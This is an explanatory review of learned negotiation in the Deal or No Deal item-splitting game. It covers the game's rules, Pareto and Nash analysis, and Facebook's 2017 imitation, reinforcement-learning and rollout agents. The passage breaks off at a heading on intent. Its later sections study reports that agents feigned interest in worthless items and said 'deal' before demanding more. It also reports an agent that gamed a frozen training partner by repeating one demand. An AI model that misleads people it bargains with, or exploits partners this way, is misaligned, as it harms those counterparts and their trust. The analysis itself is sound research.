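# Learned negotiation over item splits with hidden valuations, from Deal or No Deal onward

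## Dividing items when each side's values are private

Deal or No Deal is a game in which two players see the same small pile of books, hats and balls and must agree, by exchanging messages, on who takes what. Each player knows how many points each item is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other player. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research built the game to find out whether a neural network could learn to bargain in English. Their paper, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), released the game with a dataset of 5,808 negotiations between pairs of people, and presented the first agents trained on that dataset. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind gave a similar game to agents that began with no language.

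The game suits this kind of research because success is easy to measure by counting points, while the players' interests are mixed. Both lose if they fail to agree, but each wants the better share. Researchers still use it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) runs eight current language models on seven negotiation games, including this one.

### Older games of the same kind

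In multi-issue bargaining, two parties settle several things in one agreement, and each cares more about some of them than others. In *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent*, DeVault, Mell and Gratch (2015) credit the task to Kelley and Schenitzki (1972). In DeVault and colleagues' version, which Lewis and colleagues at Facebook took as their model, two people divide the contents of a storage locker: a painting, two lamps and three crates of records. Each person has a private table of what each item is worth to them. DeVault and colleagues wanted an animated character with whom students of negotiation could practise, so their players spoke aloud. A pair that ran out of time still earned a few lottery tickets. Lewis and colleagues kept the private tables, replaced speech with typed text and made failure to agree worth nothing.

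Lewis and colleagues also cite Fershtman's *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990), an economic model in which players disagree about which issues matter most and settle them one at a time. The result may be inefficient. Facebook's game has no agenda, so a player can cover every item in a single message and offer to swap books for hats, though the players may not think of the right swap.

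### The rules

Write *n* for the pool, meaning the number of items of each type. Write *a* for the points that one item of each type is worth to player A, and *b* for the points it is worth to player B. A deal gives A some part *x* of the pool and gives B the rest. The scores are then

A's points = *a* · *x*

B's points = *b* · (*n* − *x*)

where the dot means: multiply type by type, then add up. Without a deal both players score zero. A sees *n* and *a*, B sees *n* and *b*, and neither ever sees the other's list. Each player's private input therefore comes to six numbers, a count and a value for each of three types. Lewis and colleagues fed their networks those six numbers in 2017, and the prompt in *IB-RL* (2026), a recent paper on training language models to bargain, still has the same six.

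In Facebook's version the pool holds between five and seven items of three types. The values are random within limits:

- the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player;
- every item is worth something to at least one player;
- at least one item is worth something to both.

The last limit means the two players can never both score 10, because one of them has to go without something they want. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), who rebuilt the game for language models in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, put the highest possible combined score at 19.

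The players take turns writing whatever they like. When one of them marks that they have agreed, the conversation ends and each player separately records who gets what. Both score zero if their records conflict or if they end the game without a deal, which they may do after ten turns.

Because both players record the split separately, messages in the Facebook game aren't binding. A player can write "deal" and then record a different split. The only deterrent is that both players score zero if their records don't match.

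### Thirty possible deals, three of them efficient

Lewis and colleagues present a scenario with four books, two hats and one ball, in which one of their trained agents played as A against a person playing as B.

| | Each book (4) | Each hat (2) | The ball (1) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Worth to B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

There are 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 ways to divide this pool, and most of them are wasteful. Suppose the players split the books and hats evenly and B also takes the ball. A scores 5 with two books and a hat, and B scores 6 with two books, a hat and the ball. If A then trades its two books for B's hat, A's score rises to 10, while B gains two points and loses two, staying at 6. The first deal was therefore not Pareto optimal, since a deal is Pareto optimal when neither side can gain without the other losing.

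The books and the ball are worth nothing to A and something to B, so giving any of them to A is wasteful. That leaves only the hats to negotiate, which gives three Pareto optimal deals.

| A takes | B takes | A's points | B's points | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both hats | books and ball | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| one hat | books, ball and one hat | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 |
| nothing | everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

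The sum is the joint reward. Papers often give it as a fraction of the largest sum the scenario allows, so the first deal counts as 1, the second as 0.81 and the third as 0.63. A high rate of Pareto optimal deals can be misleading. The third deal is Pareto optimal even though A gets nothing and the pair gives up six points, and its joint reward is lower than the 11 points from the half-and-half split, which is not Pareto optimal.

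Liao and colleagues give two reference points for interpreting average scores. The average score per player would be 7.5 if the players always reached the largest joint reward. The average across all Pareto optimal deals is 6.6.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the classic answer to which efficient deal two sensible bargainers should reach. Nash wanted a rule that never picks a deal when another is better for both players, treats the players alike when their positions are alike, and picks the same deal when unchosen deals are removed. He also assumed that a player's satisfaction has no natural unit, so doubling all of A's numbers should not change the choice. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains over no agreement. This is the Nash bargaining solution. No agreement is worth zero in the Facebook game,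 so the gains are just the scores, and the solution in the example is 10 and 6. Nash also let bargainers agree on lotteries between deals, but this makes no difference here because the three efficient deals lie on a straight line and the product rises all the way to the 10-and-6 end.

In this scenario the Nash solution also has the largest joint reward, but in others the two deals can differ. For example, with one book, one hat and three balls, A might value the book at 5, the hat at 5 and each ball at 0, while B values them at 4, 3 and 1. The sum of rewards is largest when A takes both the book and the hat (10 for A, 3 for B), but the product, which Nash's rule maximises, is largest when A takes only the hat (5 for A, 7 for B). In such cases, an agent that maximises the sum will accept a more lopsided deal than Nash's rule would pick.

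Nash's example is much like the Facebook game. Two men, Bill and Jack, barter a book, a ball, a knife, a hat and some other items, and each man values a set of items at the sum of their individual values. Nash assumes that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", so Bill and Jack both know all the values. In Deal or No Deal, each side knows only its own.

### What A gains and loses by being honest

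When the table of values is hidden, the players need information to reach an efficient deal. In the example, somebody must find out that the books and the ball are worthless to A. Information also affects which efficient deal they reach, and so how they divide the two hats they both want.

*Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans* (Gratch, DeVault and colleagues) uses the standard names for the two situations. A negotiation is integrative when the parties want different things and can both gain by trading, and distributive when one side's gain is the other's loss. The example is partly integrative and partly distributive.

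The players do not start out equally ignorant. Suppose both know how Facebook drew the values. A gets nothing from books or the ball, so B must get something from each of them, and B must get something from the hats as well, since at least one type has to matter to both. With whole-number values that make the pool worth 10, only two lists are left for B: 1, 2 and 2, or 1, 1 and 4. B can rule out much less. Everything is worth something to B, and twelve different lists for A fit what B sees. Most of what there is to reveal is therefore on A's side. (The people whom Facebook recruited saw an instruction to divide the objects and get as many points as they could, and they may well have known nothing of these limits. A network that trains on a couple of thousand scenarios could pick some of them up.)

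Suppose A opens honestly and tells B that only the hats are worth anything to it. This does the first job at once, because B will ask for the books and the ball, A will agree, and no wasteful deal needs to come up. But B has also learnt that A loses nothing by giving up the books and the ball, so B can treat them as settled and ask for a hat as well. A must then choose between 5 points and a walkout, which scores zero. If A gives in, it gets 5 points and B gets 8, so A's honesty has lost it half the points it could have had.

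A might have done better by being vaguer. According to Facebook's announcement of the research, a listener in this game would naturally infer that a player who says they want the ball must value it highly. If B draws that inference about the books, A can "give up" the books and the ball in exchange for both hats, and B may feel that 6 points is a fair return. Gratch and colleagues note that a negotiator can pretend to value an item and then trade it for something of real value, and they warn that a player who reveals too much without getting anything back can be exploited. Lewis's slides on the Facebook work, *Deal of No Deal?*, list the incentive to withhold information among the reasons to study negotiation.

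A may lose by being honest, but this isn't certain, because B's threat is no stronger than A's. If A refuses to give up a hat, B has to choose between 6 points and zero, and by Nash's reasoning two fully informed and equally skilled bargainers would settle at 10 and 6 anyway. Honesty does deprive A of a bargaining chip, but its value depends on how stubborn B is, and probably on whether B thinks it fair for each side to get one hat, since hats are the only items they both want.

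Concealing values can also lead to a worse deal. If A is too convincing about wanting the books, B may offer all four of them plus one hat and keep the other hat and the ball. That deal is worth 5 to A and 4 to B. If both sides had known the true values, B could have had 8 without leaving A worse off. DeVault and colleagues observe that people in these games often withhold or misrepresent what they want, for fear of exploitation, and so miss deals that would have been better for both. But Gratch and colleagues point out that people often fail to find the efficient deals even when all the values are public, and that inexpert negotiators tend to assume from the start that whatever one side wins the other must lose.

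Some recent results with language models fit the distinction between finding good trades and pushing hard. Pan and colleagues compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user during the negotiation. The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average across seven games. The gain was 35.8% when the agents haggled over the price of a single good and 25.9% when they split 100 dollars, but there was no significant change in Deal or No Deal. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the game, where an agent can gain from both skills. That seems plausible, but the agents with users also made milder opening offers in Deal or No Deal, so they may have pushed less.

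### Rewards, practice and talk

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that came before high rewards more likely. In this game the reward arrives once, at the end, and nobody scores individual sentences. A message from the second turn therefore shares the credit or blame for a deal the players reach in the eighth.

Training a negotiation model takes thousands of practice games, and human partners are slow and expensive, so researchers use simulated ones. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the model being trained. For example, Liao and colleagues had two copies of one language model play 500 games, trained the model further on the dialogues with above-average scores, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. In two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess, theoretical guarantees show that self-play can reach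 optimal play, given a large enough model and enough computing power. Those guarantees do not carry over to games in which the players also have to cooperate with people. There, two copies can become very good at dealing with each other but remain poor at dealing with anyone else.

The choice of reward matters as much as the choice of partner. Liao and colleagues define a player's reward as its own points plus λ times the other player's points. At λ = 0 the players are self-interested and train on their own points alone. At λ = 1 they are prosocial and train on the sum of both sides' points, which in the example is 16, 13 or 10 for the three efficient deals. Both would rank the deals identically, so A would have no reason to hide anything about the books. At λ = −1 each player's reward is its margin over the other. A's rewards for the three deals become 4, −3 and −10, and B's are the same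 numbers with the signs reversed. A walkout is worth zero, so for each of these deals one player would rather walk out than accept.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as messages that do not directly affect anyone's payoff. They can still change the outcome, because a listener may act on them. Farrell and Rabin argue that how much cheap talk can convey depends on the speaker's incentive to lie. With no such incentive, it can convey everything the speaker knows. If the incentive is too strong, the words become meaningless, and in between they can convey some of the truth.

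A binding offer differs from a chat message because the other player can accept it, which fixes both scores. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a version of Deal or No Deal in which a deal closes only when one player makes a formal proposal and the other formally accepts it. Writing "I agree" in plain text has no effect. Cao and colleagues gave their agents separate channels for binding offers and chat. The difference matters most to a player who wants to mislead. If A tries to look keen on books by formally proposing to take all four and leave the hats, B can accept immediately, and A scores zero. In the chat, A can make the same claim and take it back a turn later.

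## How Facebook's 2017 agents learned to negotiate

Lewis and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate human negotiators by predicting what they write, and then tried two ways of making it earn more points. Reinforcement learning changes the network after practice negotiations. Dialogue rollouts leave the network unchanged, but before each message the agent simulates how the rest of the conversation might go. The two methods can be combined, so there were four systems to compare: imitation alone, imitation with each method, and imitation with both.

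### 5,808 conversations at fifteen cents each

The human negotiators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Lewis and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 5,000 tasks and had a 95% approval rating. They paid 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for the maximum score. A worker who settled for 5 points therefore earned as much as one who held out for 8, so workers may have bargained less hard than they would for real stakes.

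The 5,808 dialogues cover 2,236 scenarios, each with one pool of items and two lists of values. Lewis and colleagues held out 252 scenarios (526 dialogues) to test the agents on combinations they had not trained on. The dialogues average 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn, or about fifty words in total.

The workers reached agreement in 80.1% of the dialogues, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto optimal. The average score was 6.0 out of 10. This average probably covers only completed deals, though Lewis and colleagues do not say whether it counts failed negotiations as zero. If it did, the completed deals would have averaged about 7.5 points per player, which is what Liao and colleagues calculated for players who always reach the largest joint reward. The workers could hardly have matched that, because nearly a quarter of their deals were not Pareto optimal.

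Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator*, which describes a public copy of the data, reproduces one of the dialogues. The pool was three books, a hat and two balls. The first player valued the hat at 8, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing, but opened with "i love basketball and reading". The second player valued each book at 1, the hat at 3 and each ball at 2, and asked for the hat and the balls. A few messages later the first player had the hat, for 8 points, and the second had everything else, for 7. No other split gives a larger combined score. Lewis and colleagues describe their workers as generally honest, but a network trained on dialogues like this one could copy some misleading openings.

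### Imitating both speakers

Each dialogue gives two training examples, one from each player's side. An example contains that player's six input numbers *g* (the count and value of each item type), the words of the conversation *x* with markers for who wrote what, and the final split *o*, but not the partner's values.

The network is recurrent, meaning it processes text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises everything so far. A small recurrent network first turns *g* into such a summary. At each step, the main network takes the previous word and the summary of *g* and gives a probability for each possible next word. Because the values enter at every step, the network can learn links between values and words, for example that people who value the hats highly tend to write that they need them. It learns to predict the words of both speakers. During a negotiation,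 the program draws the agent's words from these probabilities until it draws the end-of-turn marker, then feeds the partner's actual reply into the network.

A separate classifier processes the finished conversation forwards and backwards, gives more weight to the words that matter most for the outcome, and predicts how many of each item each side has agreed to take. The program then chooses the most probable split in which every item goes to exactly one player, which in the earlier example means checking only thirty splits.

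Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the human data. The loss has two parts:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(*xₜ* | *x*₀ … *xₜ*₋₁, *g*) − α Σ log p(*oⱼ* | *x*, *g*)

The first sum runs over all the words in the conversations. *xₜ* is the word at position *t*, and p(…) is the probability the network assigned to it, given the words before it and the player's own inputs. A word assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.05 adds 3.0. The second sum does the same for the numbers *oⱼ* that make up the final split. θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. Lewis and colleagues set α, the weight on the second sum, to 0.5. They did not train the classifier on dialogues in which the two people had recorded different splits.

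They call the result the likelihood model, since it aims only to make the human dialogues likely.

### Fluent English and poor deals

The likelihood model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. One of Lewis's slides shows the model answering "Sounds good to me!" to a partner who claims everything.

Imitation models settle quickly partly because a likely message isn't necessarily a profitable one. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one. In a hypothetical position where 40% of people write "deal" and 60% make counter-offers in thirty different wordings, "deal" is the single most likely message, although most people refuse. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues used Facebook's code for comparison with their own system. They also found that imitation models settle quickly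 because phrases such as "deal" are so common in the data.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect imitator would accept and refuse as often as people do, and would score about as well. The likelihood model did neither. When two copies negotiated with each other, they agreed more often than people, in 87.9% of cases, but only 49.6% of their deals were Pareto optimal. The loss function may be part of the reason, because it treats all words alike, although a single word can decide the score in a negotiation. Yarats and Lewis (2017) observe in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* that writing "one" where "two" was needed can make a large difference to the reward.

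Yarats and Lewis tested a remedy that still didn't train the network for reward. Their new network first chose one of 50 codes, each representing a kind of effect that a message has on the rest of the negotiation, and then put the message into words. Trained on the same human dialogues, it averaged 6.75 points against a word-by-word imitator similar to the 2017 network. The imitator averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself. So there was more bargaining skill to learn from the human dialogues than the 2017 network had learned. But the improvement nearly vanished in conversations with people, where the new network scored 5.42 and the imitator 5.30.

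### Practice against a frozen partner

Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the likelihood model, A, by having it negotiate with a second copy, B, which stayed fixed. When both copies learned, their messages moved away from human language. A and B took turns until one of them ended the conversation. The classifier then produced a split for each side, and A received its points.

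The program next had to decide which of A's words deserved the credit. Each word *xₜ* that A wrote gets a share of the result:

R(*xₜ*) = γ^(*T* − *t*) · (*r* − μ)

*r* is the number of points A scored, and μ is A's average score over the practice conversations so far. The difference is positive when A scores above that average and negative when A scores below it. Scores are never negative, so without this subtraction no result could count against a word. *T* is the length of the conversation, and γ is a discount factor, set at 0.95, that reduces the credit for words further from the end.

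The network then changes according to a standard rule called REINFORCE:

∇L = Σ E[ R(*xₜ*) · ∇ log p(*xₜ* | *x*₀ … *xₜ*₋₁, *g*) ]

∇ gives the direction in which to adjust θ. For a single word, ∇ log p(…) is the adjustment that would make that word more probable in the same situation, and R(*xₜ*) determines the size of the adjustment and whether to reverse it. The sum covers only A's words, and E is an average over the words A might have drawn, which the program estimates from its simulated conversations.

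Suppose agent A scores 9 when its average is 6. Training then makes A's words more probable, with a weight of 3 on the final word, 3 × 0.95²⁰ (about 1.1) on a word twenty places earlier, and about 0.2 on the first word of a fifty-word conversation. If A scores 4, all its words become less probable, including the sensible ones. The method separates good moves from bad only by averaging over many conversations, and its training signal is weakest at the opening, where a negotiator might try to create a false impression.

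Lewis and colleagues trained the agent on 4,086 simulated conversations. The public dataset includes a separate list of 8,172 self-play inputs, two for each conversation, so training probably went through the list once. After every four updates to increase reward, they made one imitation update on a batch of 16 human examples to keep the agent's English close to the data. Lewis's slides describe the resulting agent as a much more aggressive negotiator and the method as sensitive to its settings.

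### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A rollout is a simulated continuation of the dialogue. The network that writes A's messages can also produce rollouts, because it learned to predict both speakers.

1. It draws 10 candidate messages from the network.
2. After each candidate it lets the network write the rest of the conversation, for both sides, until the end. It does this 5 times, so a single turn requires 50 simulated endings.
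3. For each ending, the classifier predicts the final split *o*. The program works out the points *r*(*o*) exactly, since A's own values are known.
4. It multiplies the points by the probability that the classifier gave to that split, averages over the 5 endings, and sends the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, the value of a candidate message *u* is

R(*u*) = E[ *r*(*o*) · p(*o* | *x*, *g*) ]

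where the average is over simulated endings. Lewis and colleagues included the probability because both players score zero if they record different splits. A conversation that ends in a muddle might appear to promise 10 points, but if the classifier gives its best guess a probability of only 0.1, the ending counts for 1 point.

In the earlier scenario, A values each of the two hats at 5 and the books and the ball at 0. Suppose B has just asked for the books, the ball and one hat. The table shows three of the ten candidates. All the numbers are invented.

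| Candidate message | Points × probability in five simulated endings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Ok, deal" | 5 × 0.9 in all five | 4.5 |
| "I need both hats, you can have the rest" | 10 × 0.9, 10 × 0.9, 10 × 0.8, 5 × 0.8, 10 × 0.1 | 6.2 |
| "Both hats and the ball or nothing" | 10 × 0.8, 10 × 0.6, 5 × 0.6, 10 × 0.1, 10 × 0.1 | 3.8 |

The likelihood model might well have written "Ok, deal". With rollouts, the agent asks for both hats because B accepts in most of the simulated endings. It does not make the harsher demand because the ball is worthless to A and that demand leads to more confused endings. However, each average comes from only five samples. If one of the endings worth 9 had been worth 1, the average for the second message would have dropped to 4.6, barely above the average for accepting.

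The method can only choose among messages the network proposes. With rollouts, the plan as a whole can go beyond human strategies, as Lewis's slides claim, but each candidate is still a message that an imitator of people was reasonably likely to write. Yarats and Lewis noted that the ten candidates are often paraphrases of a single intention, in which case the choice hardly matters. When they instead drew candidates with different codes, so that the messages differed in substance, the average score against an agent without rollouts rose from 7.81 to 8.41.

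The likelihood model samples a plausible human reply for the simulated partner, B, rather than choosing the reply that would maximize B's score. The agent therefore plans against the model's approximation of a typical Mechanical Turk worker. Lewis and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go, and suggest tree search as a possible extension.

### Scores against the likelihood model

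Lewis and colleagues tested the four systems against the likelihood model on held-out scenarios. In each pair of numbers, the first is the tested system's average score and the second is its opponent's.

| System | Score, failures as zero | Score in agreed deals | Agreement rate | Pareto optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood model | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 6.2 vs 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 7.9 vs 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
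| Rollouts | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 7.9 vs 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Both | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 8.8 vs 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Compared with plain imitation, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points and lowered its opponent's by 1.3, so the joint reward rose only from 10.9 to 11.3. Rollouts raised the agent's score by 1.9 and lowered the opponent's by 0.4, so the joint reward rose to 12.4. Reinforcement learning mostly taught the agent to take a larger share, while rollouts also helped it find better trades, perhaps because an agent that compares several proposals is less likely to insist on items that are worth nothing to it.

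Yarats and Lewis found a similar pattern with their later network. When neither agent used rollouts, the average score was 5.08. When only one agent used 2017-style rollouts, it averaged 7.81 and its opponent averaged 4.91, only slightly less than when neither used them. When both used them, the average was 6.57, well above the 5.08 without rollouts.

The reinforcement learning result needs more caution because the agent was tested against the same partner it had practiced with. An agent can do well in such a test by repeatedly exploiting one weakness. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) found this in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. They built an imitation model to reproduce Facebook's results, then trained it for reward with the same ratio of four reward updates to one imitation update. Its average score rose from 3.75 to 7.61 and its agreement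 rate from 59% to 86%, but it used only five different messages in 200 test scenarios. It had learned to keep asking for the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in.

He and colleagues found the same weakness in their own imitation partners, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people became annoyed. Lewis and colleagues do not report that Facebook's agents shrank to five messages, but those agents also tended to rephrase one demand turn after turn. Their advantage was much smaller against people, who more often left without a deal. The scores of 8.3 against 4.2 show that the two methods raised the agent's points against a known partner, as their designers intended, but the scores are weak evidence of general negotiating skill.

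### A simulated partner without values of its own

The system had no separate model of the partner, although Facebook's announcement introduced rollouts with the idea that chatbots can "build mental models of their interlocutors". When the network simulated B's next message, its inputs were the conversation so far and *g*, which held A's values. No part of the network was set aside for what the items were worth to B, and the training did not reward correct guesses about it.

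The network could still infer something about B. If B has written that the ball is no use to them, the simulated B will probably give up the ball, because people who write such things usually do. A's own values also carry some information about B's, because Facebook set limits on how the values were drawn. The five endings can be seen as a rough sample of the partners A might be facing, but the program never checks that a simulated partner acts on one fixed list of values. The partner might insist on the books in one message and give them away in the next, and the program would count the resulting points like any others.

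*Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness* (2020) attributes the limits of rollouts to this gap. In its experiments, agents with rollouts lost to an agent that explicitly predicted the other side's behaviour. The paper's explanation is that a rollout's reward estimates become unreliable when the partner behaves in unfamiliar ways. That fits the drop in performance against people, although predicting what a partner will do next is different from estimating what the partner values.

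He and colleagues built an agent for Deal or No Deal that did estimate the partner's values, and used the estimates in a hand-written rule. When the two sides disagree, the agent gives up the item for which its own value minus the partner's estimated value is lowest, and asks for something it believes is worthless to the partner. In the scenario with the hats, this agent, playing as B, would calculate 1 − 0 for a book, 2 − 5 for a hat and 2 − 0 for the ball. It would give up a hat and ask for a book or the ball. If the estimates are right, the rule produces the efficient trade directly. Facebook's agent could arrive at the same trade only if its network happened to generate it and it happened to score well in the simulated endings.

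Later researchers modelled opponents in several ways, and *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) treats opponent modelling as a separate topic. It is unclear how much an accurate estimate of the opponent's valuations helps. In *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), language-model agents tracked which valuations their opponent might have and ruled out more of them as the talks went on, but the best negotiator, Claude Opus, estimated its opponent's values imprecisely.

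## Feigned interest in worthless items

Facebook's agents sometimes asked for items that were worth nothing to them, then gave those items up as if making a concession. Lewis and colleagues write that the agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They mention "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no count, and they print one example dialogue. In their survey *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues include these agents among the AI systems that have learned to deceive.

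### Asking for everything but the ball

In the printed dialogue, an agent and a person negotiate over four books, two hats and one ball. The agent, which combined reinforcement learning with rollouts, valued only the hats, at 5 points each. The person valued each book at 1 point and each hat and the ball at 2.

The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, writing that the ball "is not going to give me anything". The agent then said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person agreed. The agent scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

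The opening offer would have given the agent 10 points and the person 2. By giving up the books, the agent raised the person's score by 4 points without lowering its own. Asking for the books protected the agent's share because, if it had opened by asking for the hats alone, it could only have conceded a hat, which would have lowered its score by 5 points.

The feint also didn't reduce efficiency, since the final deal is Pareto optimal and has the largest joint reward the scenario allows. Value would have been lost only if the person had accepted the opening offer, because the agent would then have received four books that were worthless to it. The joint reward would have fallen from 16 to 12, with the person bearing the whole loss. The agent would have scored 10 either way, because it asked for the worthless items on top of the valuable ones. Its only risk was that the person might walk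 out.

One dialogue can't show that the agent needed to feign interest. In another dialogue from Lewis and colleagues, an agent valued a book at 6, a hat at 4 and three balls at nothing. Without feigning interest in the balls, it opened by offering all of them for the book and the hat, and it also finished with 10 points to the person's 6.

### What the claim of deception assumes

To say that the agent learned to deceive is to assume three things:

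- the opening message misrepresented what the books were worth to the agent;
- it worked by changing what the person believed;
- the agent acquired the tactic from reward, and not from the human dialogues it had imitated.

The first assumption is a problem because a demand is not a statement of value. An offer to swap the ball for everything else can't be true or false. The agent made one remark about its own needs, that it needed the hats, and this was true. The person made the only false statement about value, since the ball was worth 2 points to them, although they may have meant only that this was too little. Checking the dialogue sentence by sentence for falsehoods would therefore flag only the person.

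But people can mislead without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering*, a psychological study of negotiators and other deceivers, distinguishes lying by commission and lying by omission from "paltering", the active use of true statements to mislead. The agent's opening resembles paltering because asking for the books suggests that the agent values them. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, a paper on business ethics, lists bluffing, exaggeration and posturing as deceptive tactics alongside outright misrepresentation.

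Pan and colleagues, who study current language models, are more permissive. They count a claim as misaligned behaviour if it is untrue or omits key information, and they cite research in which people rated deliberate misrepresentation and false promises as inappropriate in bargaining. But they exclude "preference hardening", which presumably means presenting a preference as firmer than it is, because it can be a legitimate tactic. A high opening demand seems closer to that than to a false claim, so the agent's message is misleading only in the way most ambitious first offers are.

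There is less evidence for the second assumption, about belief. Lewis and colleagues did not ask the person how much they thought the agent valued the books. The person had good reason to accept the second offer whatever they thought, because 6 points is better than zero and better than the 2 points offered a moment earlier. A large demand can make the next one look reasonable even if the listener learns nothing from it about the speaker's valuations.

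A year before the Facebook paper, *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson) described how a negotiator could benefit from giving the other side a false belief. People care about fairness as well as points, they judge fairness partly by what the other side reveals, and they lie. Nazari and Gratch, in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, describe the misrepresentation game as a formal account of how a deceptive player could gain a disproportionate share while seeming honest and fair. They tested the account on a large corpus of face-to-face negotiations between people.

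For example, suppose the person in the hat scenario assumed that the agent valued everything as they did, at 1 point for a book, 2 for a hat and 2 for the ball. The final deal would then seem generous, with 4 points for the agent and 6 for the person, though the agent actually got 10. The agent's demand for the books would have supported this assumption, but inexpert negotiators often make it anyway, so the feint may have maintained a false belief that the person already held.

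### Reward or imitation?

Lewis and colleagues do not report how often any of their four systems or the human negotiators feigned interest, so readers cannot tell whether training for reward made the tactic more common. The human data did contain misleading openings. For example, one player claimed to love reading when the books were worth nothing to them.

Lewis and colleagues argue that reward was responsible for the feigned interest. They found that the human negotiators were generally honest, so a deceptive message should have a low probability under the likelihood model. Such a message might still earn many points, and a method that selects for points would then favour it.

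The argument is reasonable, but the program's sampling method limits it. Rollouts can only choose among ten candidate messages from the network, and Lewis and colleagues doubled the network's internal score for every word before sampling, to favour likely words. This squares the odds between any two words, so a word with a one-in-ten chance against a single alternative would come up about once in eighty draws. If a deceptive message depended on that word, it would appear among the ten candidates only about 12% of the time, compared with 65% without the adjustment. So either the network had learned such messages from people often enough to propose them, or reinforcement learning had already made them more common. Counting how often the likelihood model asks for worthless items would help to decide between the two.

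The dialogue also has a simpler explanation that involves no plan to concede anything. The agent earns 10 points from any accepted demand that includes both hats, with or without the books, so the reward gives it no reason to leave worthless items out. An agent that had only learned to ask for a lot, and to ask for less after a refusal, could have produced the same dialogue.

Rollouts are the best reason to think that the agent came close to planning concessions, because it used them to choose each message by its simulated results. Suppose the network had learned that people who refuse a large demand often accept a smaller one. Some simulations of the large demand would then include a refusal, a smaller demand and a deal worth 10 points, and the agent would choose the large demand partly because of those simulations.

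The rollouts predicted only what the partner would write, whereas Lewis and colleagues say that deceit requires "hypothesising the other agent's beliefs". The network had no separate model of the partner, so nothing in the system represented the gap between the agent's knowledge and the partner's, which a deceiver exploits. The rollouts therefore support the claim that the agent chose messages for their effect on the partner's behaviour, but they do not show whether a false belief played any part in that effect.

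### Saying "deal" and then asking for more

The agents that combined both methods also had a habit of beginning a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In an example from Yarats and Lewis, one side offers two hats and the other replies, "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats".

Signalling agreement to terms it is about to change looks more like a lie than the agent's demand for the books does. There is also better evidence that reward produced this behaviour, because Yarats and Lewis found it only in models that used rollouts. A comparison of that kind is missing for feigned interest. Lewis and colleagues explain the behaviour by a pattern in the human dialogues, where messages that begin with "I agree" usually come near the end and the partner rarely keeps negotiating. In a simulated conversation, opening with "I agree" therefore makes the partner more likely to stop, and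 the new terms go through.

A false belief would not help the agent here. If a partner believed the word "deal" and recorded two hats for the agent, while the agent recorded three, the records would conflict and both would score zero. The agent gains only if the partner accepts the new terms. That was more likely between Yarats and Lewis's models, which all used the same classifier to turn a conversation into a final split, than with a person, who can read the rest of the message. Lewis and colleagues report that people found the habit frustrating, which suggests that they noticed it. The words misrepresent the agent's position, but the tactic looks more like exploiting a predictable simulated partner than misleading anyone.

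### An agent that revealed a worthless item

Yarats and Lewis also print a 2018 dialogue in which an agent tells the truth about an item that is worth nothing to it. Two models, both using rollouts, were negotiating over one book, one hat and four balls.

| | The book (1) | The hat (1) | Each ball (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the first agent | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Worth to the second agent | 0 | 6 | 1 |

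The first agent asked for the book and the hat and offered the balls. The second wanted the hat and two balls. The first replied, "The balls are worthless, I need the hat and the book." The second said it would not make a deal without the hat, and the first answered that there would be no deal. When the second asked about the balls, the first gave up the hat but kept the book. In the final deal, the first agent got the book, worth 9 points to it, and the second got everything else, worth 10 points to it. Their combined score of 19 is the highest that Facebook's rules allow in any scenario.

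The first agent revealed that the balls were worth nothing to it and still got all but one of its possible points. The disclosure did it little harm because the two sides mostly valued different items. In the scenario with the books and hats, both sides valued the hats, so a player could lose more points by being honest.

The same dialogue contains a mild version of feigned interest. The agent wrote that it "needed" a hat worth 1 point to it, threatened to walk out over it, and then gave it up for a deal worth 9 points. One message combined a true statement about the balls with an exaggeration about the hat. This agent is hard to call honest or deceptive by disposition, because it chose its messages without regard to whether they were true.

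### Does deception require intent?

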